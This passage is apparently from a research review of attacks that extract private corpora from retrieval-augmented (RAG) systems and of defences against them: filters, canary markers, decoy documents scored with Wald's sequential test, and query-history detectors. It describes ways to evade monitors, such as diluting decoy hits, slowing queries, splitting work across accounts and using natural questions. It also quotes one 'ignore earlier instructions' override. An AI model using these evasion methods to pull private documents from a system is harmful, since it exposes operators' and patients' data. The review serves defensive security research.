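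The introduction to the IKEA paper states that the attack extracts "over 91% of text chunks" with a 96% success rate. These figures match a medical run without filters that used LLaMA and the BGE embedding model and had an efficiency of 0.91. That efficiency corresponds to about 932 chunks, or 0.8% of the 112,000 entries in the corpus, because it is a share of the places in the retrieved sets, not of the corpus.

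The coverage figures assume that the team indexed the full datasets. Wang and colleagues give the number of rows in each dataset but not the size of each index. In their comparison of earlier experiments, Qi and colleagues list the full Pokémon and Harry Potter collections and about 100,000 medical entries for IKEA, but a sample of 1,000 medical entries for the original DGEA experiments.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that the medical index was large. Wang and colleagues prove that T questions chosen without regard to earlier ones can cover, on average, at most

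N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^T)

chunks of a corpus of N, with k chunks per question. For N = 1,000, k = 4 and T = 256, this is about 642. IKEA does take earlier replies into account, so it could exceed this number, but 891 different chunks out of 1,000 would require remarkably few repeats. A much larger index is the more likely explanation.

For Pokémon, the same formula gives about 704 chunks, more than the 625 that IKEA reached. The main reason for the difference is that the system answered only 69% of the questions, and the efficiency score leaves out chunks retrieved for the unanswered ones. An exposure ledger would include those chunks, so it would show coverage between 49% and 81%. The upper figure assumes that all 1,024 places held different chunks.

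The Pokémon attacker could reach a 10% coverage limit after 32 questions, but the medical attacker would need at least 2,800. A run of 256 questions on the medical corpus would stay far below the limit, so a coverage monitor would have little evidence of an attack.

The attack leaves other traces in the logs. The 256 Pokémon questions took 5,220 seconds, or about one every 20 seconds for an hour and a half. Both example questions in the paper are broad and end with "Better give me some examples." An operator could look for this pace and wording, but an attacker could easily slow down or rephrase the questions.

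No one has tested whether IKEA could copy most of a large corpus. Retrieving half of the medical entries would take at least 14,000 questions, or about 19,400 if each question drew its chunks at random. Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised IKEA needs only a constant multiple of the minimum number of questions, even for high coverage. But the proof assumes that the attacker can see which retrieved chunks are new and move on when too few are, whereas a real attacker sees only the answers and has to guess. The proof also does not establish how large the constant is.

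### What a copied corpus is worth

Coverage does not measure how useful the extracted knowledge is, so Wang and colleagues built substitute RAG systems from the answers that each attack collected. For Pokémon, they used the answers to 512 questions and tested the substitutes with multiple-choice questions on 1,000 entries. With the input filters on during the attack, IKEA's substitute answered 43% correctly, while those built from RAG-Thief and DGEA answered none correctly. In another of the team's tests, the original RAG system answered 94% of Pokémon questions correctly. The two tests may not be strictly comparable, but IKEA's substitute was clearly useful, though incomplete.

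Pokémon is the best of the three main datasets for this purpose because the language model could answer few questions about it unaided. When an attack had extracted nothing, the model answered only 17% of the Pokémon questions correctly, compared with 44% of the medical questions and 63% of the Harry Potter questions.

In a medical test, the systems had to name a patient's condition from a description of symptoms. The original system gave exactly the right condition in 41% of cases and IKEA's substitute in 38%, compared with 5% to 17% for substitutes built from the earlier attacks. If the attacker asked no more than 512 questions here too, the substitute drew on less than 2% of the corpus. A small, varied sample may contain most of what a system needs to recognise common conditions. If so, a limit of 10% would protect the rare cases and most of the text, but not the most useful general knowledge.

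### A comparison that ranks the attacks differently

Qi and colleagues benchmarked six attacks under the same conditions on medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter and Pokémon. Three of the attacks were IKEA, DGEA and RAG-Thief (under its later name, CopyBreak). The other three choose their queries at random. One makes up sentences, one strings together random word fragments, and one aims for random points in the embedding space.

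The table gives the average efficiency at the retrieval stage. The similarity threshold defence discards any chunk whose score for the query is too low. In the last two columns, each new query also had to differ from the attacker's earlier ones.

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold | No defence, varied queries | Threshold, varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% | 67.2% | 30.4% |
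| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% | 71.8% | 36.8% |
| RAG-Thief | 26.5% | 22.4% | 27.7% | 23.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% | 35.5% | 36.5% |
| Random word fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% | 25.1% | 14.3% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 7.7% |

In this benchmark, DGEA was more than twice as efficient as IKEA without a defence, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. The results differ partly because DGEA works well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the system. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA's efficiency fell sharply when the two models differed, while IKEA's barely changed. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues switched their RAG system from MPNet to BGE, DGEA's efficiency on the medical data fell from 0.41 to 0.15. An outsider would not normally know which embedding model a company uses.

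This does not explain why IKEA itself scored only 24.5%, when Wang and colleagues reported between 58% and 87% for the same system without filters. The benchmark's measure includes chunks retrieved for refused questions, which should raise its scores. The benchmark also used different embedding models and added the Enron emails, but these differences seem too small to account for the gap. Qi and colleagues suggest that varied topics do not always lead to varied questions. Forcing the questions to differ more raised IKEA's score to 35.5%, still well below the original results.

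At an efficiency of 24.5%, 256 questions that each retrieve four chunks would reach about 251 different chunks, or 20% of the Pokémon corpus instead of 49%. Both teams agree that natural questions can pass the filters, but how much these questions can extract is much less certain.

IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3% when the benchmark added the similarity threshold, although the threshold can only remove chunks. The score can rise because the benchmark divides by the number of chunks actually retrieved. If the threshold mostly removes repeats, the score goes up even though the attacker gets fewer chunks.

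Raising the minimum similarity threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 brought almost every attack's efficiency close to zero, because even IKEA's queries typically scored only about 0.4. But retrieval recall also fell sharply as the threshold rose above 0.3, so the system missed many relevant documents.

The benchmark's other defences act on the query or the answer. An intent classifier blocked most queries from every attack except IKEA. An instruction not to reveal private text also reduced leakage for most attacks, but not for IKEA. Asking the model to summarise the retrieved text lowered the similarity between answers and documents for all six attacks. IKEA's answers contained very little copied wording even without this defence. On a Chinese medical dataset, their lexical similarity to the sources was 0.23%, compared with 53% for DGEA.

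Qi and colleagues also tested SAGE, which has a language model rewrite the whole corpus before anyone can search it. SAGE reduced the semantic similarity between answers and the original documents to an average of 53.1% across all the attacks, lower than any other defence meant to protect the answers. Rewriting would cost an estimated $217 for the medical corpus and about $6,100 for the Enron emails, and would take more than ten days for each, so the team tested SAGE only on Harry Potter and Pokémon. SAGE aims to preserve the meaning of the documents, so it protects their wording better than the knowledge they contain.

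### Defences designed for copying commands

*RAGFort* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) changes both the search and how the system writes answers. It sorts chunks into topics and trains a new embedding model to push the topics further apart, which makes it harder for a query on one topic to retrieve chunks from another. A draft model, usually a smaller one, then proposes the answer, and a reference model takes over wherever a rule designed to limit sensitive content requires it.

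The team counted a chunk as recovered if an output closely matched it in both wording (ROUGE-L above 0.5) and meaning (semantic similarity above 0.85). On average, RAGFort cut recovery to 51% of the undefended level. For example, RAG-Thief recovered 57% of a medical corpus from an undefended system and 28% from a protected one. Topic separation alone cut average recovery to 75% of the undefended level, and the change to the writing alone cut it to 83%. The accuracy of ordinary answers fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

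Li and colleagues tested only explicit copying commands, using RAG-Thief and an attack they call Worm, which comes from the same research as DGEA. Their measure would probably miss most of the leakage from natural questions, because the wording overlap for IKEA's answers averaged only about 0.3. Separating the topics may not help much either, because an attacker sweeping the corpus can ask about each topic directly, without drifting from one to the next.

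*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* describes CanaryRAG, which inserts random marker strings into the retrieved chunks. An ordinary answer would not normally include these markers, so the system stops writing as soon as one appears. An attacker might tell the model to leave out strange strings or to encode its output. To catch this, the system also runs a hidden second request that combines the user's query with an instruction to copy the text. If too few markers appear in that output, something in the query is probably suppressing them, and the system blocks the query.

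The test used three RAG systems with 500 chunks each and allowed up to 1,500 attempts per attack. On the medical system, the attack by Di Maio and colleagues recovered 97.4% of the chunks without a defence and 1.6% with CanaryRAG. Across all the systems and attacks, CanaryRAG reduced recovery to 4% of its undefended level, and RAGFort reduced it to 60%. CanaryRAG wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of ordinary queries. When attackers knew about the markers and tried to hide them, it detected about 95% of their attempts, or between 23% and 52% without the hidden request.

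CanaryRAG is a strong defence against copying commands, but the paper did not test it on natural questions. It left them out on the grounds that paraphrased answers lose too much detail to rebuild the original documents. This is reasonable for a novel but not for repair instructions. A natural question gives CanaryRAG nothing to detect, since the answer contains no markers and the hidden request produces them as expected. Some attacks in the test did ask for paraphrases or summaries, but as part of an order to reveal the retrieved text.

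The paper also suggests blocking users who trigger several flags within a set number of queries. If the limit is three flags in twenty queries, and false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 0.15% per query, an honest user has about a four in a million chance of being blocked in any twenty queries. This rule keeps a short history, but only of flags, so a sweep that triggers none could continue indefinitely.

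### Making retrieval less predictable

Besides two detectors that examine more than the current query, Wang and colleagues tried to disrupt IKEA by mixing irrelevant documents into the retrieved set. For each of IKEA's natural questions, the system replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of its candidates with documents drawn from the 100 least relevant in the corpus.

Replacing 10% cut IKEA's efficiency on Pokémon to 0.13, compared with 0.56 under the input filters. But the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to 0% on Pokémon and from 34% to 1% on the medical data, so the defence protected these two collections by making the service useless. On Harry Potter, accuracy fell from 91% to 64%.

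Such severe damage is hard to explain. Replacing one or two of sixteen candidates should leave most of the relevant text in place, and the reranker should then discard the irrelevant documents. Replacing 50% also did not consistently do more damage than replacing 10%. A flaw in the team's implementation of the replacement could explain both results, so a more careful version might do less harm to the answers, but it might also do less to stop the attack.

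A milder experiment used a method from Grislain that picks the similarity threshold partly at random, with a differential privacy guarantee. This lowered IKEA's efficiency from 0.93 to 0.55 on the medical data, from 0.85 to 0.75 on Harry Potter and from 0.75 to 0.55 on Pokémon. The system also retrieved 10% to 21% fewer documents, which may have made ordinary answers worse, although the experiment did not measure this. The value of ε was 0.5, and if that applies to each question separately, the basic bound on the total ε reaches 128 by the end of a single run.

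## Experiments on detecting extraction from a sequence of RAG queries

Extraction attacks that use natural questions pass most filters that check one query at a time, so detecting them requires examining the whole sequence of queries. Few experiments have tried this. In the most direct one, Wang and colleagues built two detectors and tested them on IKEA, the extraction attack they introduced in the same paper.

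### A sequence detector against IKEA

The sequence detector is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, trained to distinguish attackers' series of queries from those of ordinary users. The semantic detector is based on *ControlNET* (2025), a firewall for RAG systems. It compares a language model's internal activations on a query with the pattern that harmless queries produce. For example, a command to ignore earlier instructions and return the system prompt shifts the activations noticeably.

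| Detector | Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | DGEA | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Sequence | RAG-Thief | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Sequence | IKEA | 0.76 | 3% | 24% |
| Semantic | DGEA | 1.00 | 100% | 99% |
| Semantic | RAG-Thief | 0.99 | 97% | 99% |
| Semantic | IKEA | 0.75 | 0% | 11% |

Both detectors caught nearly all of the older attacks, but those attacks contain copying commands that ordinary input filters also stop. Against IKEA, the semantic detector did barely better than flagging users at random, which would catch 10% of extractors at a 10% false positive rate.

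The AUC of 0.76 makes the detector look more useful than these detection rates do, because most of that score comes from false positive rates above 10%, where the detector catches a little over 80% of extractors on average. It can therefore recognise many ordinary users as harmless, but a sizeable minority of them look at least as suspicious as most extractors do. No operator could flag a third of its customers to get the higher detection rates.

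### What the detector had to tell apart

The sequence detector was trained on examples of all three attacks, including IKEA. A real operator would rarely have such examples in advance, which makes the poor result more discouraging. However, the result is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the length or number of the sequences, or state whether the detector received the retrieved sets or only the text of the queries. IKEA used 256 questions in the main experiments, but the detector may have received far fewer.

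For ordinary behaviour, the paper cites "human-rag interaction data" from *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *DialogueForge* generates general chatbot conversations and does not involve RAG. It takes the opening exchange of a real conversation from one of two public collections (413 and 1,002 conversations). One language model then plays the user and another the chatbot, for at most six or twelve turns. The instructions include the topic of the original conversation to keep the new one close to it. Wang and colleagues may have used this method to simulate conversations with a RAG system, but they do not describe doing so.

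These gaps make it hard to tell whether the test was too hard or too easy. If the team cut the attacks to the length of the conversations, the detector had at most twelve questions from each extractor. At four chunks per question, those could retrieve up to 48 chunks, which is under 4% of the smallest corpus (Pokémon) and about 0.04% of the medical one, so a detector would have little evidence to use. But if the ordinary users were chatting about unrelated subjects, the topic alone could reveal an extractor. On a real support desk, everyone asks about the same products. Simulated users who keep to one topic are also easier to distinguish from a sweep of the corpus than a consultant with thirty clients would be.

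The experiment therefore shows that one trained detector did badly on IKEA, but it does not test a coverage ledger. If the detector read only text, it had no information about which chunks the questions retrieved. If it did see the retrieved sets, it still had to learn from examples how to track coverage, which a ledger counts exactly. Every new chunk an extractor retrieves adds to the ledger, even if the question looks ordinary. Nobody knows how many ordinary users would reach the same coverage, so a ledger might separate extractors from ordinary users better or worse than this detector did.

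### What the detection rates would mean for an operator

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to extractors. At a false positive rate of 10%, the sequence detector catches 24 extractors and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 99,900 accounts, so about one flag in 417 is correct. Staff who spent five minutes on each flagged account would need more than 800 hours to check them all. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches three extractors and wrongly flags 999 other accounts, so about one flag in 334 is correct.

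With 24 extractors caught, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.024% for half of the flags to be correct. Even measuring that rate would be difficult, because a test with 4,000 ordinary users would produce only one false alarm on average.

At the 10% setting, extractors trigger a flag 24% of the time and ordinary users 10% of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an extractor by 2.4. A flag is weak evidence on its own, but it can contribute to a strong case when combined with other independent evidence.

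### Adding up evidence with Wald's test

*MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) plants decoy documents in a collection and keeps a running score of how each user's queries interact with them. The score follows Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which flags the user, clears the user or waits for more evidence after each observation. Four of the six researchers also worked on IKEA.

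Let O_t be what the operator observes at query t. Let f₁(O_t) be the probability of that observation if the user is an extractor, and f₀(O_t) the probability if the user is not. After n queries the score is

S_n = ln[f₁(O₁)/f₀(O₁)] + … + ln[f₁(O_n)/f₀(O_n)].

The operator chooses α, the acceptable rate of false alarms, and β, the acceptable share of missed extractors. The test flags the user once S_n reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the user once it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

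Suppose, as an invented example, that extractors hit a decoy in 5% of their queries and other users in 0.5%. Each hit adds ln(0.05/0.005), or 2.30, to the score, and each query without a hit adds ln(0.95/0.995), or −0.046. If the operator accepts 0.1% false alarms and 10% missed extractors, the test flags a user whose score reaches 6.80 and clears one whose score falls to −2.30. It would therefore flag a user with four hits in the first fifty queries and clear a user with none.

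An extractor's score rises by 0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.046 ≈ 0.071 per query on average. Wald's formula for the average number of queries before the test reaches a decision on an extractor is

[(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / 0.071 ≈ 83.

In the service with 100 extractors, this test would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 100 ordinary users, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. However, 83 questions can retrieve up to 332 chunks, which would be 26% of a corpus with 1,270 entries but only 0.3% of one with 112,000.

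The result depends heavily on how often ordinary users hit decoys. If they hit them in 2.5% of queries instead of 0.5%, the average would rise from 83 queries to about 590. The calculation also assumes that hits are independent. A customer whose fault resembles a decoy might retrieve it repeatedly, and the test would count each repeat as new evidence.

An operator also has to decide whether to restart the test after it clears a user. If clearance is permanent, an extractor can ask fifty narrow questions and then start the sweep. Restarting the test makes false alarms accumulate. In the illustration, an ordinary user gets a decision after about 66 queries on average, so 6,600 queries would mean about 100 tests and a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

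### How MemPot makes its decoys

*MemPot* (ICML 2026) is meant for AI agents that search stored documents or records of past interactions. The stored documents work the same way as a RAG corpus.

MemPot first chooses embeddings for the decoys so that extractors retrieve them and ordinary users don't. A small neural network learns from 256 samples of each attack to predict an extractor's next query, and a language model writes 500 ordinary queries for each collection. In training, one attack query is mixed with ordinary ones, and the program adjusts the decoys until the attack query can be identified from the similarity between the decoys and the queries that retrieve them. If the average loss on this task with K queries is L, an extractor's score must rise by at least ln K − L per query when the test uses the true probabilities, so a lower loss guarantees faster detection. Another term in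 the training objective keeps the decoys from clustering together.

MemPot then turns each embedding into text. A language model writes the decoy piece by piece, keeping the versions that best match the embedding and read well. It also favours text that follows from a harmless summary of the subject and does not resemble any private document.

The paper proves that detection with the best decoys is, on average, at least as fast as the best test without decoys. Decoys that no one retrieves change nothing, so the best placement is at least as good as having none. The result assumes that the detector knows the true probabilities and that training finds the best placement. The theorem doesn't give the size of any speedup, which has to be measured in experiments.

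### MemPot's results

The tests used 20,000 medical conversations and 9,460 Pokémon entries, and the RAG system retrieved four documents per query. Decoys made up 2% of each collection, or roughly 400 and 190 documents. Each attacker asked 64 questions. The table gives detection rates for IKEA's natural-question sweeps at false positive rates of 1% and 10%.

| Detector | Medical AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% | Pokémon AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% |
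|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNET | 0.46 | 0% | 2% | 0.88 | 2% | 56% |
| Language model judging each query | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0% | 13% |
| Sequence detector without decoys | 0.70 | 11% | 27% | 0.78 | 22% | 34% |
| MemPot | 0.96 | 42% | 91% | 0.99 | 67% | 98% |

The sequence detector without decoys did about as well as the one in the IKEA paper, which suggests the earlier result was not a fluke. The team calls the detector without decoys "optimal", but it is a trained transformer, and a better design might outperform it. ControlNET's AUC on IKEA varied from 0.46 to 0.88 between the two collections, so the 0.75 in the IKEA paper may be a poor guide to other corpora.

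MemPot's improvement is large and comes early. The 64 questions could retrieve at most 256 documents, which is 1.3% of the medical collection and 2.7% of the Pokémon one, so they would not have reached a 10% coverage limit on either. Decoys could therefore make up for the main weakness of a ledger on a large corpus, which is that an extractor can take hundreds of chunks before coverage looks unusual.

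Most flags would still be wrong in the service with 100 extractors. At the medical detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch 42 extractors and flag 999 ordinary users, so about one flag in 25 would be correct.

MemPot needed an average of nine questions to detect IKEA on the medical data and seven on Pokémon, compared with 17 and 14 for the sequence detector. These averages are for a test with both permitted error rates set at 10%. Allowing fewer false alarms would require more questions.

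MemPot did even better on two agents' records of past interactions, where it caught 98% and 100% of IKEA attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The sequence detector caught 20% and 17%. But each memory held only 300 records, and 64 questions that each retrieved three or four records could cover much of it, so an attacker would have trouble avoiding twelve decoys.

Detection sometimes got worse as the memory grew. When 200 records were added to the memory of a health-records agent, the detection rate for one attack fell from 97% to 67% at a 1% false positive rate, even with all the decoys refitted. The rate for another attack fell from 86% to 56%, and for a third it stayed at 81%. For the other agent, a shopping assistant, detection stayed at or near 100%. The largest collection in the experiments had 20,000 documents, so it is unclear how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands.

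The decoys did little harm to ordinary use. Accuracy on Pokémon questions stayed at 98%, and the shopping agent's success rate fell from 44.6% to 43.8%. Counting decoys added almost no delay, whereas having a language model judge every query added about a second.

### Where the evidence for decoys is weak

By default, *MemPot* replaces the ratio f₁/f₀ in Wald's test with the number of decoys in a retrieved set divided by the number of real documents, after adding a small constant to each. This compares decoys with real documents, whereas Wald's ratio would compare two kinds of user. If one of four retrieved documents is a decoy, the ratio is about one third and its logarithm is negative, so the hit makes the user look less suspicious. The score rises only when decoys outnumber real documents. It can still rank users well, as the measured detection rates show, but Wald's guarantees about error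 rates do not apply to it.

A language model simulated the ordinary users in the experiments. The paper reports no test with real users, or with simulated users who had good reason to read widely. A trainee nurse who asks about every illness might hit few decoys if they lie in gaps between subjects that only a mechanical search would explore. MemPot would then distinguish her from an extractor, which a coverage ledger cannot do. But if anyone who moves from topic to topic tends to hit decoys, MemPot would flag her too. Testing it on honest users who read widely could settle this.

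The training data included samples of the same kinds of attack that the team later tested. The attackers also did not know about the decoys, and an informed attacker might do better. The sample decoys in the paper are visibly garbled. The medical one contains "sugar-crate-loads", and the Pokémon one breaks off in the middle of a name. An extractor who noticed such text in an answer could avoid that part of the corpus. An operator could reduce this risk by logging the hit but removing the decoy before the model writes its answer.

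An extractor could also dilute the evidence by mixing in narrow questions that hit no decoy. In the invented example with a 5% hit rate, adding three such questions for every two from the sweep would keep the average score almost flat. The attack would need two and a half times as many questions but might never trigger a flag. The extra questions would not lower coverage, though, so an operator could use decoys for early warning and a coverage limit to stop extractors the decoys miss.

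### When repeated retrieval is the warning sign

Membership inference attacks try to find out whether a particular document is in the corpus. Their questions concentrate on that document, so coverage hardly rises. *Five Queries Are Enough* describes one such attack, MEntA, which reached an AUC of up to 0.991 with five questions per document. If the system retrieves three chunks per question, five questions add at most fifteen chunks to a ledger.

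The paper tested MEntA against two detectors that judge each query separately. One uses a GPT-4 model to decide whether the query is an attack. The other, Mirabel, flags queries that are unusually similar to a single stored document. The table covers three collections of scientific and medical texts.

| Collection | GPT-4: attack queries flagged | GPT-4: ordinary queries flagged | Mirabel: attack queries flagged | Mirabel: ordinary queries flagged |
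|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 6% | 3% | 74% | 60% |
| SCIDOCS | 26% | 15% | 99% | 88% |
| TREC-COVID | 6% | 8% | 45% | 52% |

On TREC-COVID, both detectors flagged ordinary queries more often than attacks. Mirabel performs poorly because a good question about a specialised subject is often close to one particular document. People also ask follow-up questions and reword queries that did not work.

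The paper proposes monitoring sessions for repeated retrieval of the same document. When this happens, the system could ask the user to verify their identity, temporarily refuse to answer, or give shorter, more general answers that leave out rare details. The paper also suggests extending Mirabel to measure how much the queries in a session overlap in meaning, which might reduce false alarms. It did not test any of these proposals. Its ordinary queries were separate questions, not sessions, so the experiment cannot show how often honest users return to the same document.

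Like a limit on overlap, a monitor for repeated retrieval would flag the clinic's asthma patient and miss the sweep. An operator worried about both attacks would need a measure for each, and if each measure wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary users, together they could flag up to 2%. A membership attacker could also spread five questions over several days, or put unrelated questions between them, so the length of the monitoring period would matter a great deal.

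### The missing test of a coverage ledger

Searches of the 2026 literature found only one experiment, in *MemPot*, that tested session auditing against extraction from a RAG corpus. *MemPot* counts decoys, not the share of the corpus that a user has retrieved, and the searches found no experiment that tested a coverage limit.

Recent evaluations still concentrate on single queries. The February 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues included no defence that keeps a query history. In April, *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* described itself as the first systematic study of detection-based defences against RAG extraction, but its detector looks for planted markers while the system writes an answer. The "active defense" in *SNAPRAG*, from November, is a safety model that checks each request and the retrieved documents before the system answers. It lowered the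 share of the corpus that SNAPRAG extracted by 0.3 to 17.8 percentage points on five RAG agents. A blocked request used up one of the attacker's queries, but the safety model judged each request without using earlier ones.

Two other papers measure something close to what an auditor would need. Kim and colleagues, who use chunk coverage to test RAG systems for faults, compared choosing questions that retrieved new chunks, choosing questions that overlapped with earlier ones, and choosing at random. The first method resembles an extractor who can see the retrieval log, and the second a customer with a single problem. The team did not use coverage to tell users apart, but the same set-up could show how quickly an extractor's ledger diverges from a customer's.

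*One Retrieval to Cover Them All* (2026) defines a session as the set of documents that together answer an honest user's need, and counts the searches required to retrieve a chosen share of them. If a user needs ten documents and three searches together find nine, the system takes three searches to reach 90%. The purpose is to reorganise the collection so that people need fewer searches. A security test could use similar data to estimate how many documents honest users retrieve, which an operator would need to know before setting a coverage limit.

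## Experiments on query-history detection in other machine-learning systems

Since 2017, researchers have built many detectors that keep a history of queries to machine-learning systems other than RAG. Most protect image classifiers or models that companies sell access to by the query. Attackers who want to fool a classifier usually need many near-identical queries, while those who want to copy a model gain more from varied queries, as do those trying to extract a RAG corpus.

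### Near-duplicate queries to image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a classifier puts it in the wrong category. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can find one by changing a picture a little, checking the result and repeating this thousands of times. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argued that this series of attempts is much easier to spot than a single altered image, which is hard to recognise.

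The detector keeps each account's recent queries. A neural network gives similar-looking images similar embeddings. For each new image, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier images from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. It flags the query if the average is below a threshold. The team set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order.

The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. An attack called NES needed about 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary attack needed 14,720 and triggered 288. Both triggered one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate because the detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The attacks always succeeded eventually, but the service would close an account at each detection, so the attacker would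 need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture.

That protection depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers can get them easily, so their system compares each query image with those from all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a window along the image and turns the contents of each window into a hash, a short code that is hard to convert back into pixels. Fifty of these hashes form the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint, the system rejects the query.

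Blacklight detected all five tested attacks on all four image datasets. It usually needed two to seven queries, but 19 to 48 for the Boundary attack. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries because it clears an account's history after each detection and then needs about 50 more queries to detect the attack again. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

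Blacklight can use one query history for all users because different users rarely submit nearly identical images. A shared ledger works less well for RAG because legitimate users need the same popular chunks. Resets also weaken Blacklight less than they weaken a coverage ledger. Even if Blacklight cleared its database every day, an attacker who waited for a reset after each rejection would need about three years to complete the fastest attack, since each reset allows only about one more useful query. Resetting a coverage ledger restores an extractor's full allowance.

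### Attackers who adapt

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers who adapted to stateful defences raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a simple model, which is easiest to follow in one dimension. Every query is a point on a line, and the detector flags any query that rounds to the same whole number as an earlier one. Ordinary queries each lie near a whole number of their own, but a share α_fp of them stray past the halfway mark and cause false alarms. An attacker starts from an ordinary query and adds random changes with standard deviation β. The detection rate α_det then has an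 upper limit:

α_det ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β))(1 − α_fp),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With β = 0.25 and 1% false alarms, the detector can catch at most 95% of the altered queries. If the attacker spreads the queries out to β = 1, the limit falls to 39%, and accepting 10% false alarms raises it only to 44%.

A more general theorem gives a similar limit for real images, and tests on up to a million images confirmed the pattern. Spreading queries out makes an attack on a classifier less effective, because distant images reveal less about how the classifier treats one particular picture. An anchor-concept sweep, however, reaches more of the corpus when its questions are further apart, which is the worst case for a detector that looks for similar queries.

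One defense against adaptive attackers was to examine many queries together. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is very low, and adds up the similarities in each connected group. Suppose a simpler detector flags only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5. An attacker could evade it by sending 200 queries, each after the first having a similarity of 0.3 to its closest earlier query, but the 199 links would add up to about 60. The system uses a statistical test to find groups with unusually high totals, and a neural network then checks whether their structure resembles an attack.

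Across six attacks and four image collections, this system flagged 96% of attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight, and wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary ones. Adaptive attackers succeeded 4.08% of the time against it, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, another detector based on image fingerprints. However, it took about 20 queries to detect an attack, four times as many as either of the other two. Its neural network had also trained on examples of the same attacks, so a new attack might do better against it.

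Query Provenance Analysis assumes that an attacker's queries resemble one another and that ordinary queries vary widely. The reverse is true on a support desk, so the system would probably treat the questions an attacker uses to sweep the corpus as unrelated, harmless queries.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) addresses false alarms, which can occur when, for example, a surveillance camera sends hundreds of nearly identical frames for innocent reasons. The detector groups similar queries, then examines the classifier's confidence scores in order. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, which leaves a pattern over time that the researchers did not expect in ordinary footage. The detector's true positive rate reached 100%, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for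 an earlier method. It also remained effective against an adaptive attack. Still, if the 6% applied to individual users, a service with 10,000 customers would wrongly flag 600.

Part of this idea might work for RAG, because the full IKEA attack also uses each reply to choose the next question. But customers do the same when they ask follow-up questions, and an extractor can work through a prepared list without adapting.

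### People who copy a model

In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes how attackers use earlier results to choose more informative queries, so they need fewer of them. Model extraction is more like corpus extraction than fooling a classifier is, because the attacker wants to learn how the model behaves over a wide range of inputs.

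*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) reported that its detector caught all earlier extraction attacks with no false positives. The detector checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution. The artificial inputs in many early attacks disturb that distribution, but natural images may not. *D-ADD* (2025) tested an attack that sent pictures of clothing to a model that recognises handwritten digits, and concluded that PRADA is unsuitable for such attacks. RAG filters have the same weakness, since they catch commands to copy text but let natural questions through.

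SEAT, a detector from 2021, could force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model, according to Hooda and colleagues. They attribute its success to the attacks' use of highly similar queries, so the figure is a poor guide to how many accounts a corpus sweep would require. Even if the figure did apply, the protection would depend on how hard it is to open an account.

Linking colluding accounts would make it harder to split an attack among them. *FDINet* (2023) compares the features of incoming queries with those of the model's training data. Queries from the same extraction strategy deviate from the training data in similar ways, which can help identify colluding accounts. A RAG operator could similarly look for shared phrasing habits, although extractors could vary their phrasing.

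### Measuring how much of a model a user has covered

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues designed the monitor most similar to a RAG coverage ledger in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017). It works on decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, the endpoint that gives the answer. With two numerical features, such as income and age, each leaf is a rectangle on a chart, and every point inside it gets the same answer.

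For each user and leaf, the monitor stores the smallest rectangle that contains all the user's queries there. The service tells users which leaf each query reached, so they can infer that every other point in this smaller rectangle belongs to the same leaf. The monitor then calculates

extraction status = Σ pᵢ × (area the user has covered in class i / total area of class i),

where pᵢ is the share of the training data in class i. With more than two features, it uses volumes instead of areas.

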